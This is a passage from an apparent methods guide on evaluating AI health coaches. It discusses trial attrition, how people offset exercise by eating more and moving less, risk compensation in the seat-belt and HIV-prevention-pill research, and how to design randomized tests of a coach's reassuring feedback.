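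The other 743 people are harder to deal with. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second. Some of that fall probably reflects who came back, because people with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return, other recorded traits being equal. In the chatbot trial of 285 people, by contrast, the more distressed participants were more likely to leave. An evaluator therefore can't assume that missing participants are always worse off.

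Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction. It starts by estimating each person's chance of returning from their recorded traits. It then adds a term $\lambda_i$ to the equation for well-being among those who returned:

$$\text{expected well-being}_i = \text{prediction from recorded traits}_i + c\,\lambda_i$$

The term is largest for people who returned even though their traits made returning unlikely. They probably had some unrecorded reason to return, and $c$ estimates how such reasons relate to well-being.

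To separate the two, the model requires a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to their later well-being. Zhang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used the number of tasks each person had already had approved there. The odds of returning roughly doubled for each standard deviation increase in approvals.

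The data can't show whether approvals are otherwise unrelated to well-being. Someone who has completed thousands of online tasks may be out of work or spend little time with other people, and either could lower well-being. The method also assumes that the unrecorded factors follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't eliminate bias from factors they didn't observe. The correction also can't show whether chatbots caused the lower well-being found among people who kept using them heavily, because chatbot use wasn't randomized.

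Much of this attrition occurred because 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific by the time of the second survey. The researchers had no other way to contact them because Prolific's rules had kept them from collecting identifying information. Of the about 478 people who were still active, 439 (92%) answered. An evaluator planning to follow people for a year should recruit through a clinic, an insurer or another organization that can keep in touch with them, and ask at the start for a phone number and the name of someone who will know if it changes.

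## Measuring how people compensate through eating, moving and resting

Even with complete data on every participant, a trial can overstate a coach's benefit if it measures only the exercise that the coach prompts. People who exercise more may also eat more, move less during the rest of the day, or burn less energy at rest. A coach might be able to influence eating and moving because they are behavior, but energy use at rest is physiological, and people can't change it just by deciding to. Some behavior is also hard to control. For example, people may fidget less after exercise without noticing, as Flack, Stults-Kolehmainen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Altered motivation states for physical activity and ‘appetite’ for movement*.

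Suppose a coach adds 300 kcal of exercise a day (a kcal is what food labels call a calorie). The user eats 90 kcal more and burns 60 kcal less by moving less at other times, while energy use at rest stays the same. The remaining energy deficit is

$$300 - 90 - 60 - 0 = 150 \text{ kcal a day}$$

and the offset rate is 1 − 150/300, or 50%. A wristband that records all movement would show a gain of 240 kcal and an offset of only 20%, because it can't detect the extra food.

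Body weight reflects both offsets. Researchers often assume that a person loses a kilogram for every 7,700 kcal of deficit. By this rule, a deficit of 300 kcal a day leads to a loss of 6.5 kg over 24 weeks, and 150 kcal a day leads to a loss of 3.3 kg. The rule overestimates weight loss over long periods because a lighter body burns less energy, so people will probably lose less than predicted even if they don't compensate by eating or moving differently.

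### Weight loss at three amounts of exercise

Church, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *Changes in Weight, Waist Circumference and Compensatory Responses with Different Doses*, compared predicted with actual weight loss in inactive, overweight or obese postmenopausal women. They randomly assigned the women to no exercise or to one of three amounts of supervised exercise for six months. They analyzed data from 411 women, excluding the few exercisers who did 85% or less of their assigned exercise.

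| Exercise, minutes a week | Predicted loss, kg | Actual loss, kg (95% interval) | Lost less than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.0 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.0) | 54% |
| 136 | 2.0 | 2.1 (1.4 to 2.9) | 53% |
| 194 | 2.7 | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.2) | 73% |

The women who exercised most lost about as much weight as those who exercised least. The group that exercised most lost about 45% less than predicted, while the other two groups lost at least as much as predicted.

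However, the table shows changes over time, not differences from the control group. The women who didn't exercise lost weight too, and no difference in weight loss between the four groups was statistically significant. All four groups also reported eating less by the end. If the controls lost 0.7 kg, for example, the smallest amount of exercise caused only 0.7 kg of the 1.4 kg its group lost, and its offset rate was 30%.

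The step counts show the same problem. The women wore step counters except during their exercise sessions. In the first month, exercisers took about 5,300 steps a day, compared with an average of about 4,900 before the trial, so they don't seem to have compensated. But the controls took about 6,100, which suggests that the exercisers moved less than they otherwise would have. By the sixth month the gap was about 400 steps and no longer statistically significant. It was also similar for all three amounts of exercise, so it can't explain why only the women who exercised most fell short of the prediction.

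In that group, the shortfall started to grow around week 10 but became statistically significant only in week 19, so a 12-week trial would probably have missed it.

### Eating more or moving less

E-MECHANIC was a later trial designed to find out how people compensate. It was to assign inactive adults with overweight or obesity to no exercise or one of two amounts of supervised treadmill exercise for 24 weeks (Myers, Johnson and colleagues, 2014, *Examination of mechanisms (E-MECHANIC) of exercise-induced weight compensation*). The two amounts were about 700 and 1,760 kcal a week, or 100 and 250 a day (*Exercise-induced Changes in Central Adiposity During an RCT*). The smaller amount is roughly what someone might burn on a daily walk suggested by a coach.

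The researchers estimated how much people ate without relying on their memories. Participants drank doubly labeled water, which contains rare, heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The body loses both in water, but it also loses some of the oxygen in exhaled carbon dioxide. Researchers compare how fast the two disappear to work out how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and from that how much energy the person uses. Someone whose weight is steady must be eating about as much energy as they use. If their weight is changing, the researchers adjust for the energy stored or lost.

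*Effect of different doses of supervised exercise on food intake, metabolism* (2019) reports results for 171 of the 198 participants. By the end, the group doing less exercise was eating 91 kcal a day more than at the start (95% interval 35 to 146), and the group doing more exercise was eating 124 kcal a day more (65 to 183). Controls ate about the same as before. Changes in energy use at rest and in movement outside exercise did not differ between the groups. The group doing less exercise lost 1.5 kg less than predicted, and the group doing more lost 2.7 kg less.

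Dividing the extra energy eaten by the energy burned in exercise gives an offset rate of about 90% for the smaller amount of exercise and 50% for the larger. A rough calculation from the weight results gives about 70% and 50%. People who exercised more compensated more in total but offset a smaller share of their exercise. The estimate for the smaller amount is very uncertain, because the interval for extra eating runs from about a third of the energy burned to well over 100%.

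Flack and colleagues describe a similar pattern in other research, where groups burning 1,500 and 3,000 kcal a week through exercise both compensated for roughly 1,000 kcal, or 67% and 33% of what they burned. The women in Church and colleagues' trial showed the opposite pattern, losing less weight than predicted only at the largest amount of exercise. The middle group in that trial did as much exercise relative to body weight as the group doing the smaller amount in E-MECHANIC, yet lost as much weight as predicted. E-MECHANIC included men and younger adults, and its participants exercised harder, but nobody knows whether that explains the difference. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that an offset rate from one exercise program applies to another.

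A much smaller trial suggested that people compensate mainly by moving less. In *Energy Compensation Following a Supervised Exercise Intervention in Women Living With Overweight/Obesity*, Riou, Jomphe-Tremblay and colleagues (2019) randomized 21 women to low- or moderate-intensity exercise. Both groups aimed to burn 1,500 kcal a week for three months. Doubly labeled water measurements showed no significant rise in the women's total energy use. Their activity outside exercise seemed to fall in the first week and stay lower. Food records showed no significant change in eating.

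This is weak evidence that exercise made the women move less at other times. The trial had no group without exercise, and the researchers calculated other activity by subtracting exercise, rest and digestion from total energy use. If they overestimated the energy used in exercise, the error would look like a fall in other activity. Motion sensor data from the women's arms and thighs did not match the apparent fall.

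The trial's most striking result also depends on two participants. With everyone included, women compensated for an average of 49% of the exercise at low intensity and 53% at moderate intensity. Riou and colleagues thought two women with extreme results in the moderate group had almost certainly been dieting. When they removed these two, the group's average rose to 161%.

Larger bodies of evidence are also mixed. Flack and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which 15 of 36 studies reported a fall in activity outside exercise. They also describe a study of previously inactive people training for a half marathon. The men's total energy use rose over the first 20 weeks but had leveled off by week 40, even though they were training more. Some studies have found that energy use at rest falls with training, but others have not.

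### Is actual weight loss only 30 to 40% of predicted?

*Exploring Strategies to Promote Exercise as a Viable Obesity and Chronic Disease* (Flack, Stults-Kolehmainen and colleagues, 2025) says well-controlled trials have consistently found that exercise alone produces only 30–40% of the predicted weight loss. This reasonably describes many long trials with a lot of exercise, but it isn't a general rule.

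An earlier review, cited by Church and colleagues, found that people in studies lasting more than 25 weeks lost on average about 30% of the weight predicted. In Church and colleagues' own trial, the group assigned the most exercise lost 54% of the predicted weight and the other exercise groups lost at least 100%. These figures are not adjusted for the control group. In E-MECHANIC, the larger amount of exercise produced about half the predicted weight loss. Riou and colleagues cite their own earlier review, which found that people compensated for only about 20% of their exercise on average, but closer to 100% in longer programs.

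The comparison group matters here too. Myers and colleagues describe a 16-month trial in which the exercising men lost 5.2 kg, 19% of the predicted 27.4 kg. The exercising women didn't lose any weight, but the women who didn't exercise gained weight, so exercise may have prevented a gain. Without that comparison, the exercising women's result would look like an offset of 100%.

### Less weight loss with a wearable

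*Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention* (Jakicic, Davis and colleagues, 2016) reports the IDEA trial, which tested whether a wearable would help people lose more weight over two years. For six months, 470 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35 followed the same program of diet, exercise and counseling. One group then got an armband that tracked activity, along with software for logging food. The other group logged food and exercise on the study's website, so the trial compared two ways of monitoring behavior.

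The researchers had planned to detect an extra loss of 2.3 kg with the armband. After two years, however, the armband group had lost 3.5 kg and the website group 5.9 kg, so the armband group had lost 2.4 kg less (95% interval 1.0 to 3.7).

Jakicic and colleagues looked for differences in activity and diet that might explain this. None was statistically significant after they corrected for testing many outcomes. At 12 months, the change in moderate or vigorous activity was 87 minutes a week less favorable in the armband group. But the gap had been 99 minutes at six months, before anyone had an armband, so the armband probably didn't cause it.

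The diet results are even less useful, because by the end the armband group reported cutting 169 more kcal a day than the website group despite losing less weight. Participants may have misremembered or misreported what they ate.

Low use of the armband is another possible explanation. Those who wore it at all did so on a median of 170 days, for about four hours on a typical day of use. Jakicic told Science News that people might have become bored with the technology. The trial could not test whether low use affected the result, because the researchers did not randomize how much people wore the armband. Low use could easily explain a lack of benefit, but it explains a worse result only if logging on the website was more helpful than the armband and its software.

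People may instead have seen how many calories they had burned and felt free to eat more. The trial did not test that idea either, so the cause remains unknown. The result is also not typical of wearables. *Effectiveness of Wearable Trackers on Physical Activity in Healthy Adults* pooled four trials that measured weight, and found no significant effect in either direction.

### Eating after exercise and moral licensing

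Moral licensing is the idea that a good act makes people feel entitled to a bad one, such as eating cake after a workout. But people may also eat more after exercise because they are hungry. A coach's praise and calorie counts could encourage licensing even if the workout didn't make anyone hungrier.

One experiment separated the two explanations. *Compensatory eating after exercise in everyday life* (Reily, Pinkus and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which everyone cycled until they had burned 120 kcal. The researchers falsely told some people that they had burned 50 kcal and others 265 kcal. Those who thought they had burned more ate more in a taste test afterwards. Since everyone had done the same amount of exercise, the difference must have come from what they believed about it.

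Other laboratory evidence gives less support to licensing. Reily and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which people ate only slightly more after exercise than after a session without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Individual responses also vary from one session to the next. Another team tested people in three pairs of exercise and rest sessions, and only 21% were consistent in whether they ate more after exercise.

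Reily and colleagues also ran two diary studies, in which 48 and 55 people reported their meals and exercise every evening for 28 days. In both, meals after exercise were less likely to be unhealthy than randomly chosen meals on days without exercise. This is surprising in the first study, because the researchers had chosen people who said they ate less healthily after at least 30% of their workouts. The second study also recorded portion sizes, and meals after exercise were larger. Hunger explains larger but healthier meals better than licensing does. However, participants chose when to exercise, and may have chosen days when they were already trying to eat well.

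People can also eat a larger meal without eating more over the whole day. In an eight-week walking program that Reily and colleagues describe, people ate more in the three hours after exercise, but their daily intake did not rise. An evaluator who recorded only the next meal would have found compensation that was absent from the daily total.

In E-MECHANIC, people who compensated more became more likely to believe that healthy behavior makes up for unhealthy behavior. They also reported more appetite, more cravings for sweet food, worse sleep and more pain. The beliefs may have led them to eat more, or they may have eaten more because they were hungry and justified it afterwards.

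If licensing is part of the problem, warning people about it might help. West, Guelfi and colleagues (2018) randomized 45 inactive adults to eight weeks of supervised cycling, either alone or with a 90-minute workshop on avoiding unhealthy food as a reward for exercise. The workshop group also got food diaries and weekly reminder emails.

The workshop did not change people's belief that exercise earns them unhealthy snacks, or how much they ate when the researchers left them alone with chocolate, cookies and fruit. The workshop group reported less extra eating on exercise days than before and the control group didn't, but the difference between the groups' changes was not statistically significant (P = 0.089). Seven of the 21 controls dropped out, compared with one of the 24 people in the workshop group, which also makes the comparison less reliable. The study was too small to show whether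 warnings work.

### Why health can improve without weight loss

An energy offset of 50% doesn't necessarily halve the health benefit of exercise, because exercise trains the heart and muscles even if people eat more afterwards. In Church and colleagues' trial, women's fitness rose by 3.7%, 6.9% and 8.0% from the smallest to the largest amount of exercise, but fell by 2.7% in the control group. Fitness improved most in the group that exercised most, even though those women lost little weight. All three exercise groups also had smaller waists by the end, and this didn't depend on how much weight they lost.

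West and colleagues found lower blood pressure and better fitness in both groups after eight weeks, but no significant change in weight. Both groups exercised, so the trial can't show how much of this would have happened without exercise.

The right offset to measure therefore depends on the coach's purpose. Extra eating matters a great deal if the goal is weight loss, but it may be part of the benefit for a thin 75-year-old who needs stronger legs. Sitting for the rest of the day could cancel some of the gain in movement whatever the person weighs.

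### How to measure compensation to a coach

Both groups should wear the same type of wristband, including on days without exercise, because people may rest the day after a workout. Skipping another workout counts as substitution. The wristband can also record sleep, which may affect how much people move and eat the next day. Measuring in the first two weeks, at three months and after at least six months would catch an immediate fall in activity and a slower change like the one Church and colleagues found.

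The expected gain must count only the energy that exercise adds. In Riou and colleagues' low-intensity group, a session burned 352 kcal, but that was only 290 kcal more than the women would have burned at rest. If an app counted all 352, the women would seem to have offset 18% of the expected gain even if none of them had compensated.

Weight needs repeated measurements because a deficit of 150 kcal a day removes only about 0.6 kg in a month, and daily changes in water and food in the gut can hide a loss that small. Both groups could weigh themselves at home every morning for two weeks at each stage, and the evaluator could compare the averages. The scales, like the wristbands, should hide their readings from participants.

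Changes in weight and movement can be used to estimate roughly how much eating has changed. In the worked example, the energy people spend on movement rises by 240 kcal a day, but their weight falls as if the deficit were 150 kcal. If energy use at rest hasn't changed, they must be eating about 90 kcal more a day. Wristbands can be quite inaccurate at estimating calories burned, so it is worth measuring energy use with doubly labeled water in a random subsample.

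Diet records can show what people eat and when, but they are poor at detecting a change as small as an extra 90 kcal a day. Judging by the width of the intervals in the two trials, a study would need roughly 90 people per group to detect that change with E-MECHANIC's method, and about 1,100 with IDEA's diet questionnaires. It makes more sense to ask for diet records on a few random days, including weekends, and use them to identify the extra food rather than count every calorie.

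The evaluator can also test a warning by randomizing people within the coached group. Half would get an occasional message that a walk burns less energy than many snacks contain, and the other half would get one of the same length on another topic, such as shoes. A second randomization could decide whether the app shows calories burned, which would test in daily life what the false-feedback experiment found in the laboratory. The main outcome should be weight or total movement, not the snacks people report. This part of the trial has to be large, because detecting a drop in extra eating from 90 to 45 kcal a day with E-MECHANIC's method would take about 350 people per group.

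## Testing whether feeling protected leads to more risk

A coach's praise may also encourage users to take risks unrelated to food. Since the 1970s, economists have argued, mostly about cars, over whether people who feel protected take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. Their debate produced a method evaluators can use to tell whether a protection fell short because people took more risks or because it was weaker than expected.

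### Peltzman's argument about safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and other safety features in cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers would respond by taking more risk. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

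1. Fast or careless driving has a benefit, such as a shorter trip, and a cost, which is a higher chance of dying in a crash.
2. A seat belt makes a crash less deadly, so driving faster now costs the driver less safety.
3. People usually buy more of something when its price falls. Drivers therefore choose more speed and give back some of the safety they gained.
4. Pedestrians and cyclists meet the faster cars without a seat belt, so some of the harm shifts to them.

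The argument doesn't determine how much of the safety gain drivers will give back. It could be a tenth or all of it. Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis, in which people keep adjusting their behavior until the risk they feel matches the risk they are willing to accept. The theory implies an offset rate close to 100% in the long run, unless something changes how much risk people accept. Vrolix notes that Wilde never explained how to measure the level of risk people accept, which makes the theory hard to test.

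Peltzman found an offset of about 100%. He used death rates from before the regulations to predict what later rates would have been without them, and the actual rates were no lower. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result Peltzman was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died.

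### Why other researchers found a smaller offset

This result depends on the prediction, which other researchers soon disputed. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which also contains Peltzman's reply, Joksch objected that the model left out important factors and that some of its variables were arbitrary. He rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) showed that reasonable changes to the model changed the result. Graham and Garber's analysis suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.

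Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, looked for the offset directly. They used data up to 1981, added factors such as truck traffic and the average weight of cars, and modeled deaths inside cars separately from deaths of pedestrians and cyclists. They found some sign that safer cars led to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but the increase was much too small to cancel the lives saved inside cars.

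In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" but stood by the basic theory. According to him, the remaining dispute is over how large the response is in particular cases.

### Telling riskier behavior from a weak device

Suppose engineers predict that a safety device will cut drivers' injuries by 20%, but injuries fall by only 15%. The offset rate is 1 − 15/20, or 25%. The formula gives this rate whether drivers became more reckless or the engineers' prediction was too high.

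Engineers' estimates often come from settings where behavior can't change in response to a safety device. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) points out that a crash test holds driving constant. Police accident reports cover only people who crashed, so they can't show whether a device changed the number of crashes. If a seat belt makes someone willing to drive through a snowstorm, neither source will show it. Expert ratings of an AI coach's answers are similar to a crash test because they assess the advice but not what a reassured user does next.

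One solution is to measure an outcome that the protection can't improve but that riskier behavior would make worse. For seat belts, that outcome is deaths and injuries among people outside the car. In the example, suppose drivers' injuries per crash really fall by 20% but the number of crashes rises by 6.25%. Drivers' injuries then fall by 15% (0.8 × 1.0625 = 0.85), and pedestrians' injuries should rise by about 6.25%. If pedestrians' injuries haven't changed, the 20% figure was probably too high.

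Early applications of this test to seat-belt laws seemed to support Peltzman. Vrolix describes a study of Britain's 1983 law, after which casualties among car drivers fell by 23% but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. The researchers were cautious about the cause, and because the study covered one law in one country, other changes around the same time could have contributed.

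Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had better data. US states adopted their laws in different years, and surveys recorded how many people wore belts. Comparing deaths with belt use would be misleading because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the laws produced, much as estimating the complier effect relies only on the changes in use that a random offer produces. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside them.

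Belts still saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the official estimate of 5,536. Treating the shortfall as risk compensation would give an offset rate of 46% to 73%. But without a clear rise in deaths outside cars, an inflated official estimate is at least as good an explanation. (The test isn't perfect, since someone who speeds on an empty road endangers nobody outside the car.)

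Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. In most of their analyses, they found no effect on people outside cars. But when they gave more weight to populous states, switching to this stricter enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four analyses.

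A small offset is therefore still possible, but it would be unlikely to cancel the benefit. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles and 5,000 outside them. A 5% fall in deaths inside vehicles would mean 1,750 fewer deaths a year, while even a 10% rise in deaths outside them would add 500.

### HIV prevention pills

Health researchers have used the same kind of test on pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), pills that prevent HIV. The pills don't prevent gonorrhea or chlamydia, so a rise in those infections among people taking PrEP would suggest that they are having riskier sex.

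*Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* explains that a standard comparison of the groups in a placebo-controlled trial can't measure risk compensation, which is taking more risks because one feels protected. Nobody knows who has the real drug, so both groups should feel equally protected. The comparison therefore measures the drug's effect on the body but not how knowing one has the drug changes behavior.

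In *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men to start HIV-prevention pills at once or after a year, and told them which group they were in. All of the men had recently had anal sex without a condom. The group that started at once had 1.2 HIV infections per 100 people a year, compared with 9.0 in the group that waited, a reduction of 86% (90% interval 64 to 96).

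Some men probably did take more risk. After a year, 21% of those who started at once reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of those who had to wait. About a quarter of the men didn't return that questionnaire, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

The infections are harder to interpret because men who came in to collect pills were also screened more often, and more screenings find more infections. Doctors diagnosed at least one bacterial sexually transmitted infection in 57% of the men who started at once, who had 4.2 screenings on average, and in 50% of the others, who had 3.6. After McCormack and colleagues adjusted for the number of screenings, the odds of a diagnosis were about the same in the two groups (odds ratio 1.07, 90% interval 0.78 to 1.46).

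This adjustment is questionable because getting the pills affected how often men were screened. Men who had taken a risk may also have asked for more tests. Testing everyone on the same schedule would have avoided the problem. An AI coach that sends people to the doctor could similarly make its users look sicker, because doctors would find illnesses that had gone undiagnosed.

The offset rate, the share of the pills' protection that riskier sex cancelled, depends heavily on the expected gain. In iPrEx, a large placebo-controlled trial, the pills cut HIV infections by 44% overall and by 92% among people with the drug in their blood. PROUD's offset rate is −95% if the expected gain is 44%, and 7% if it is 92%. The negative rate probably means that more of the men in PROUD than in iPrEx took their pills, not that they had safer sex. The 92% is also an uncertain benchmark, because iPrEx didn't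 randomize who took the pills regularly.

### Other evidence on the pills

Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, studied beliefs in a blinded trial by asking participants which pill they thought they had. Among participants who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom at the start, those who believed they had the drug were no more likely to report it later than those who believed they had the placebo (risk ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4).

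The comparison between participants who believed they had the drug and those who believed they had the placebo is observational, even though the trial was randomized. The first group had reported more partners before taking any pills (12.8 against 7.7), so the two groups already differed. Nearly two-thirds of participants said they didn't know which pill they had, and everyone received monthly counseling on reducing risk.

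*Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (Toh, Lépine and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Senegal that randomly assigned 500 women to immediate or later referral for HIV-prevention pills. Three to eight months after referral, women in the immediate group were 11 percentage points more likely to say they had used condoms with all of their last three clients (95% interval 0.8 to 21.2), the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. Contact with health workers may have made condoms easier to get, or women on the pills may have felt more pressure to give the approved answer. The analysis included only 308 of the 500 women, so the result is weak evidence that the pills made sex safer, but somewhat better evidence against a large increase in risk.

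Studies without a randomized comparison tend to find more risky sex among people taking PrEP, the pills that prevent HIV. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes a review of 18 studies, mostly randomized trials, that found no link between the pills and riskier sex. It also describes a review of 16 studies in which men knew they were taking the drug, most of which found more sex without condoms. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 people taking the pills in Madrid and found that condom use fell while the number of partners stayed about the same.

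Some of this contrast may be real, because people who know they have a working drug have more reason to relax than people who might be taking a placebo. But the Madrid study had no comparison group, and people who seek the pills are already at high risk. *Global Epidemiologic Characteristics of Sexually Transmitted Infections Among Individuals Using Preexposure Prophylaxis* (Ong, Baggaley and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies in which 23.9% of people had chlamydia, gonorrhea or early syphilis when they started. A high infection rate among users therefore doesn't show that the pills caused it. PROUD is the best guide, and it suggests that a minority of users took more risk and that the pills' protection against HIV far outweighed the effect of that risk.

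People have raised similar fears about other protections. Underhill (2013), in *Risk-Taking and Rulemaking*, mentions vaccines against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, and statins, which lower cholesterol. Bicycle helmets raise the same question. Each needs its own version of the pedestrian test:

- For the HPV vaccine, researchers could count infections that it doesn't prevent, such as chlamydia.
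- For helmets, they could count crashes per mile ridden, because head injuries per crash would miss any extra crashes.
- For statins, they could measure weight or calories eaten. Cholesterol is a poor test, because the drug may hide the effect of a worse diet.

Comparing statin users with non-users would also introduce selection bias. A doctor who prescribes a statin has usually just told the patient that their cholesterol is too high, and the patient might change their diet because of that news, even without the drug.

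### When a large offset is likely

People can respond to a protection by taking more risk only if they notice it, have a reason to want the riskier behavior, and are free to choose it. Vrolix describes a similar checklist by James Hedlund, who also asked whether a measure changes how safe people feel or how easy the task is.

Brakes and airbags illustrate the first condition. A driver feels the effect of better brakes at every stop but has no contact with an airbag until a crash. Several studies in Vrolix's review found more compensation for devices that prevent crashes than for devices that reduce injuries in a crash. However, Maheshri and Winston cite earlier work in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of both early airbags and antilock brakes.

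The strength of the protection matters too. Suppose it cuts the danger of each risky act by a share $e$, and people respond by taking a share $x$ more of those acts. Their risk is then $(1-e)(1+x)$ times what it was, which gives

$$\text{offset rate} = \frac{x(1-e)}{e}$$

The offset reaches 100% when $x = e/(1-e)$. The table shows how much more risk people would have to take to cancel protections of different strengths.

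| Protection | Cut in risk | Extra risk-taking that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| A coach that adds a little walking (invented) | 5% | 5% |
| The device in the worked example | 20% | 25% |
| Seat belts, according to crash tests | 45% | 82% |
| HIV pills in PROUD | 86% | 614% |

The figure for PROUD already includes any change in the men's behavior, so they would have had to take about seven times as much risk as they did to lose the benefit. This model is simple, but it helps explain why risk compensation can occur and still matter little when protection is strong.

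AI coaches may be in a worse position. Users can see a health score every morning, may well enjoy a drink or a lazy weekend, and are mostly free to have one. If the coach reduces the risk of heart disease by only a few percent, a small increase in drinking or smoking could cancel the gain. A coach that reassures users without protecting them is worse still, because no gain offsets the extra risk. The Illinois wellness program may have come close to this, because employees offered it felt slightly less at risk but were not measurably healthier.

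### Randomizing reassurance from an AI coach

To test whether reassurance makes people take more risk, an evaluator can give everyone the same coach and randomize how it describes their health. A trial that compares a coach with no coach can't isolate the effect of reassurance.

For example, half of the users could read that they are fitter than 60% of people their age, and the other half that they are less fit than 40%. If we ignore ties, both statements are true of the same person, so the test doesn't require lying to anyone. The evaluator could separately randomize whether users see a daily health score. This gives four groups, and the evaluator can estimate the effect of each choice from the whole sample.

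Reassuring words might also encourage people to exercise, so the trial should measure total movement as well as these risks:

| Risk | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking | Anonymous survey answers, plus a blood test for alcohol use in a random subsample | People may hide drinking from a coach that praises them |
| Smoking | A breath or saliva test | Someone may stop for a day before the test |
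| Missed screening | Clinic or insurance records for people due a test | Some people get tested elsewhere |
| Overtraining | Hard workouts after bad sleep or reported pain, and injuries | More exercise brings some extra injuries even without recklessness |
| Delayed care | Days between a worrying symptom and contact with a clinician | A coach may help people notice symptoms sooner |

Toh and colleagues used a survey method that could help measure drinking. Researchers show one random group a list of statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I had more than four drinks on one day last week." People report only how many statements are true, not which ones. If the averages are 1.6 and 1.9, about 30% of people had more than four drinks. Nobody has to admit directly to heavy drinking, but the harmless statements add random variation, so the method needs a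 larger sample than a direct question.

The evaluator should also ask a random subset of participants how likely they think they are to get, say, heart disease. If the reassuring wording didn't make anyone feel safer, finding no extra drinking is weak evidence against risk compensation. Only a subset should be asked because the question might remind people of the danger.

Studying some of these outcomes takes a lot of people. Suppose 30% of users miss a screening test that is due when the wording is neutral, and 34% miss it when the wording is reassuring. By the sample-size formula used earlier for illness, a trial needs about 2,130 people who are due for a test in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one user in ten is due, the evaluator has to start with more than 40,000 users, which would be easy for a large company but out of reach for most university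 researchers.

The test should also run for months, because people's reactions can change as they get used to the coach. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, drivers seem to have become more careful and accidents fell sharply, but Vrolix reports that accidents returned to earlier levels within a year. Users might similarly relax when they first see a high score, then ignore it after a few months. Or they might relax only later, once they trust the coach because it has been right a few times.

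### Does the enjoyment of extra risk count as a benefit?

Suppose the reassured users do drink more. Whether this makes the coach worse depends partly on what the evaluator thinks a coach is for.

David Henderson, an economist who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the car results, recalls on Econlib that he pointed out at the time that driving faster saves time, which drivers value. Peltzman was asking whether the regulations had reduced deaths and injuries as intended, not whether their total benefits exceeded their costs.

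Peltzman's own model supports Henderson. A driver with a seat belt could drive as before and keep all the extra safety. If a well-informed driver speeds up instead, the driver must prefer the shorter trip to the safety given up. Underhill therefore describes risk compensation as trading safety for something else the person values, and treats it as rational unless there is reason to think otherwise, such as the person misjudging the danger or someone else bearing it.

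A health account counts only the effect on health, while a welfare account also counts the value of the time or pleasure the user gains from the riskier behavior. Suppose a coach would add 2 days of good health a year, but its user responds by drinking a few more beers, which takes away half a day. In the health account, the net gain is 1.5 days and the offset rate is 25%.

If the user would knowingly give up 0.8 days of health for those beers, the gain in the welfare account is 2 − 0.5 + 0.8, or 2.3 days, so the user is better off than with no offset. But if the user thought the beers did almost no harm and would give up only 0.2 days for them, the gain is 1.7 days, and the extra drinking was a mistake even by the user's own standards. If the user also drives home after the beers, the danger to everyone else on the road must be subtracted from both accounts.

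One good objection to taking people's choices at face value is that many people sign up for a coach because they want help resisting things they enjoy. Someone who joined in January to drink less may not agree in March that the extra beers were a benefit, even if nobody misled them about the risk. An evaluator could ask people when they enroll which habits they want to change, and leave the pleasure of those habits out of the welfare calculation.

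The randomized test can help show whether mistaken beliefs about the score explain the extra drinking. Another group could get the reassuring score along with a plain statement that it doesn't take alcohol into account. If the extra drinking disappears in this group, the score had probably misled people, and the company should change the score. If the extra drinking continues among people who read and understood the statement, there is a stronger case for treating it as a choice, though dependence on alcohol could produce the same result.

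## Counting the care, activity and company the coach replaces

An AI coach can replace medical care, other healthy activities and the company of other people. For example, someone who postpones a blood-pressure check because the coach has already answered their question is using the coach as a substitute for the check. Postponing it because the app shows a good week is risk-taking rather than substitution. Whether a substitution is a loss depends on what the coach replaces.

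| What the coach replaces | A gain | Roughly neutral | A loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy activity | Cycling instead of running on a sore knee | A walk at six instead of the same walk at seven | A walk alone instead of badminton with friends |
| Professional care | A sound answer instead of a needless visit for a cold | A reminder that the clinic would have sent anyway | Reassurance instead of an examination of a changing mole |
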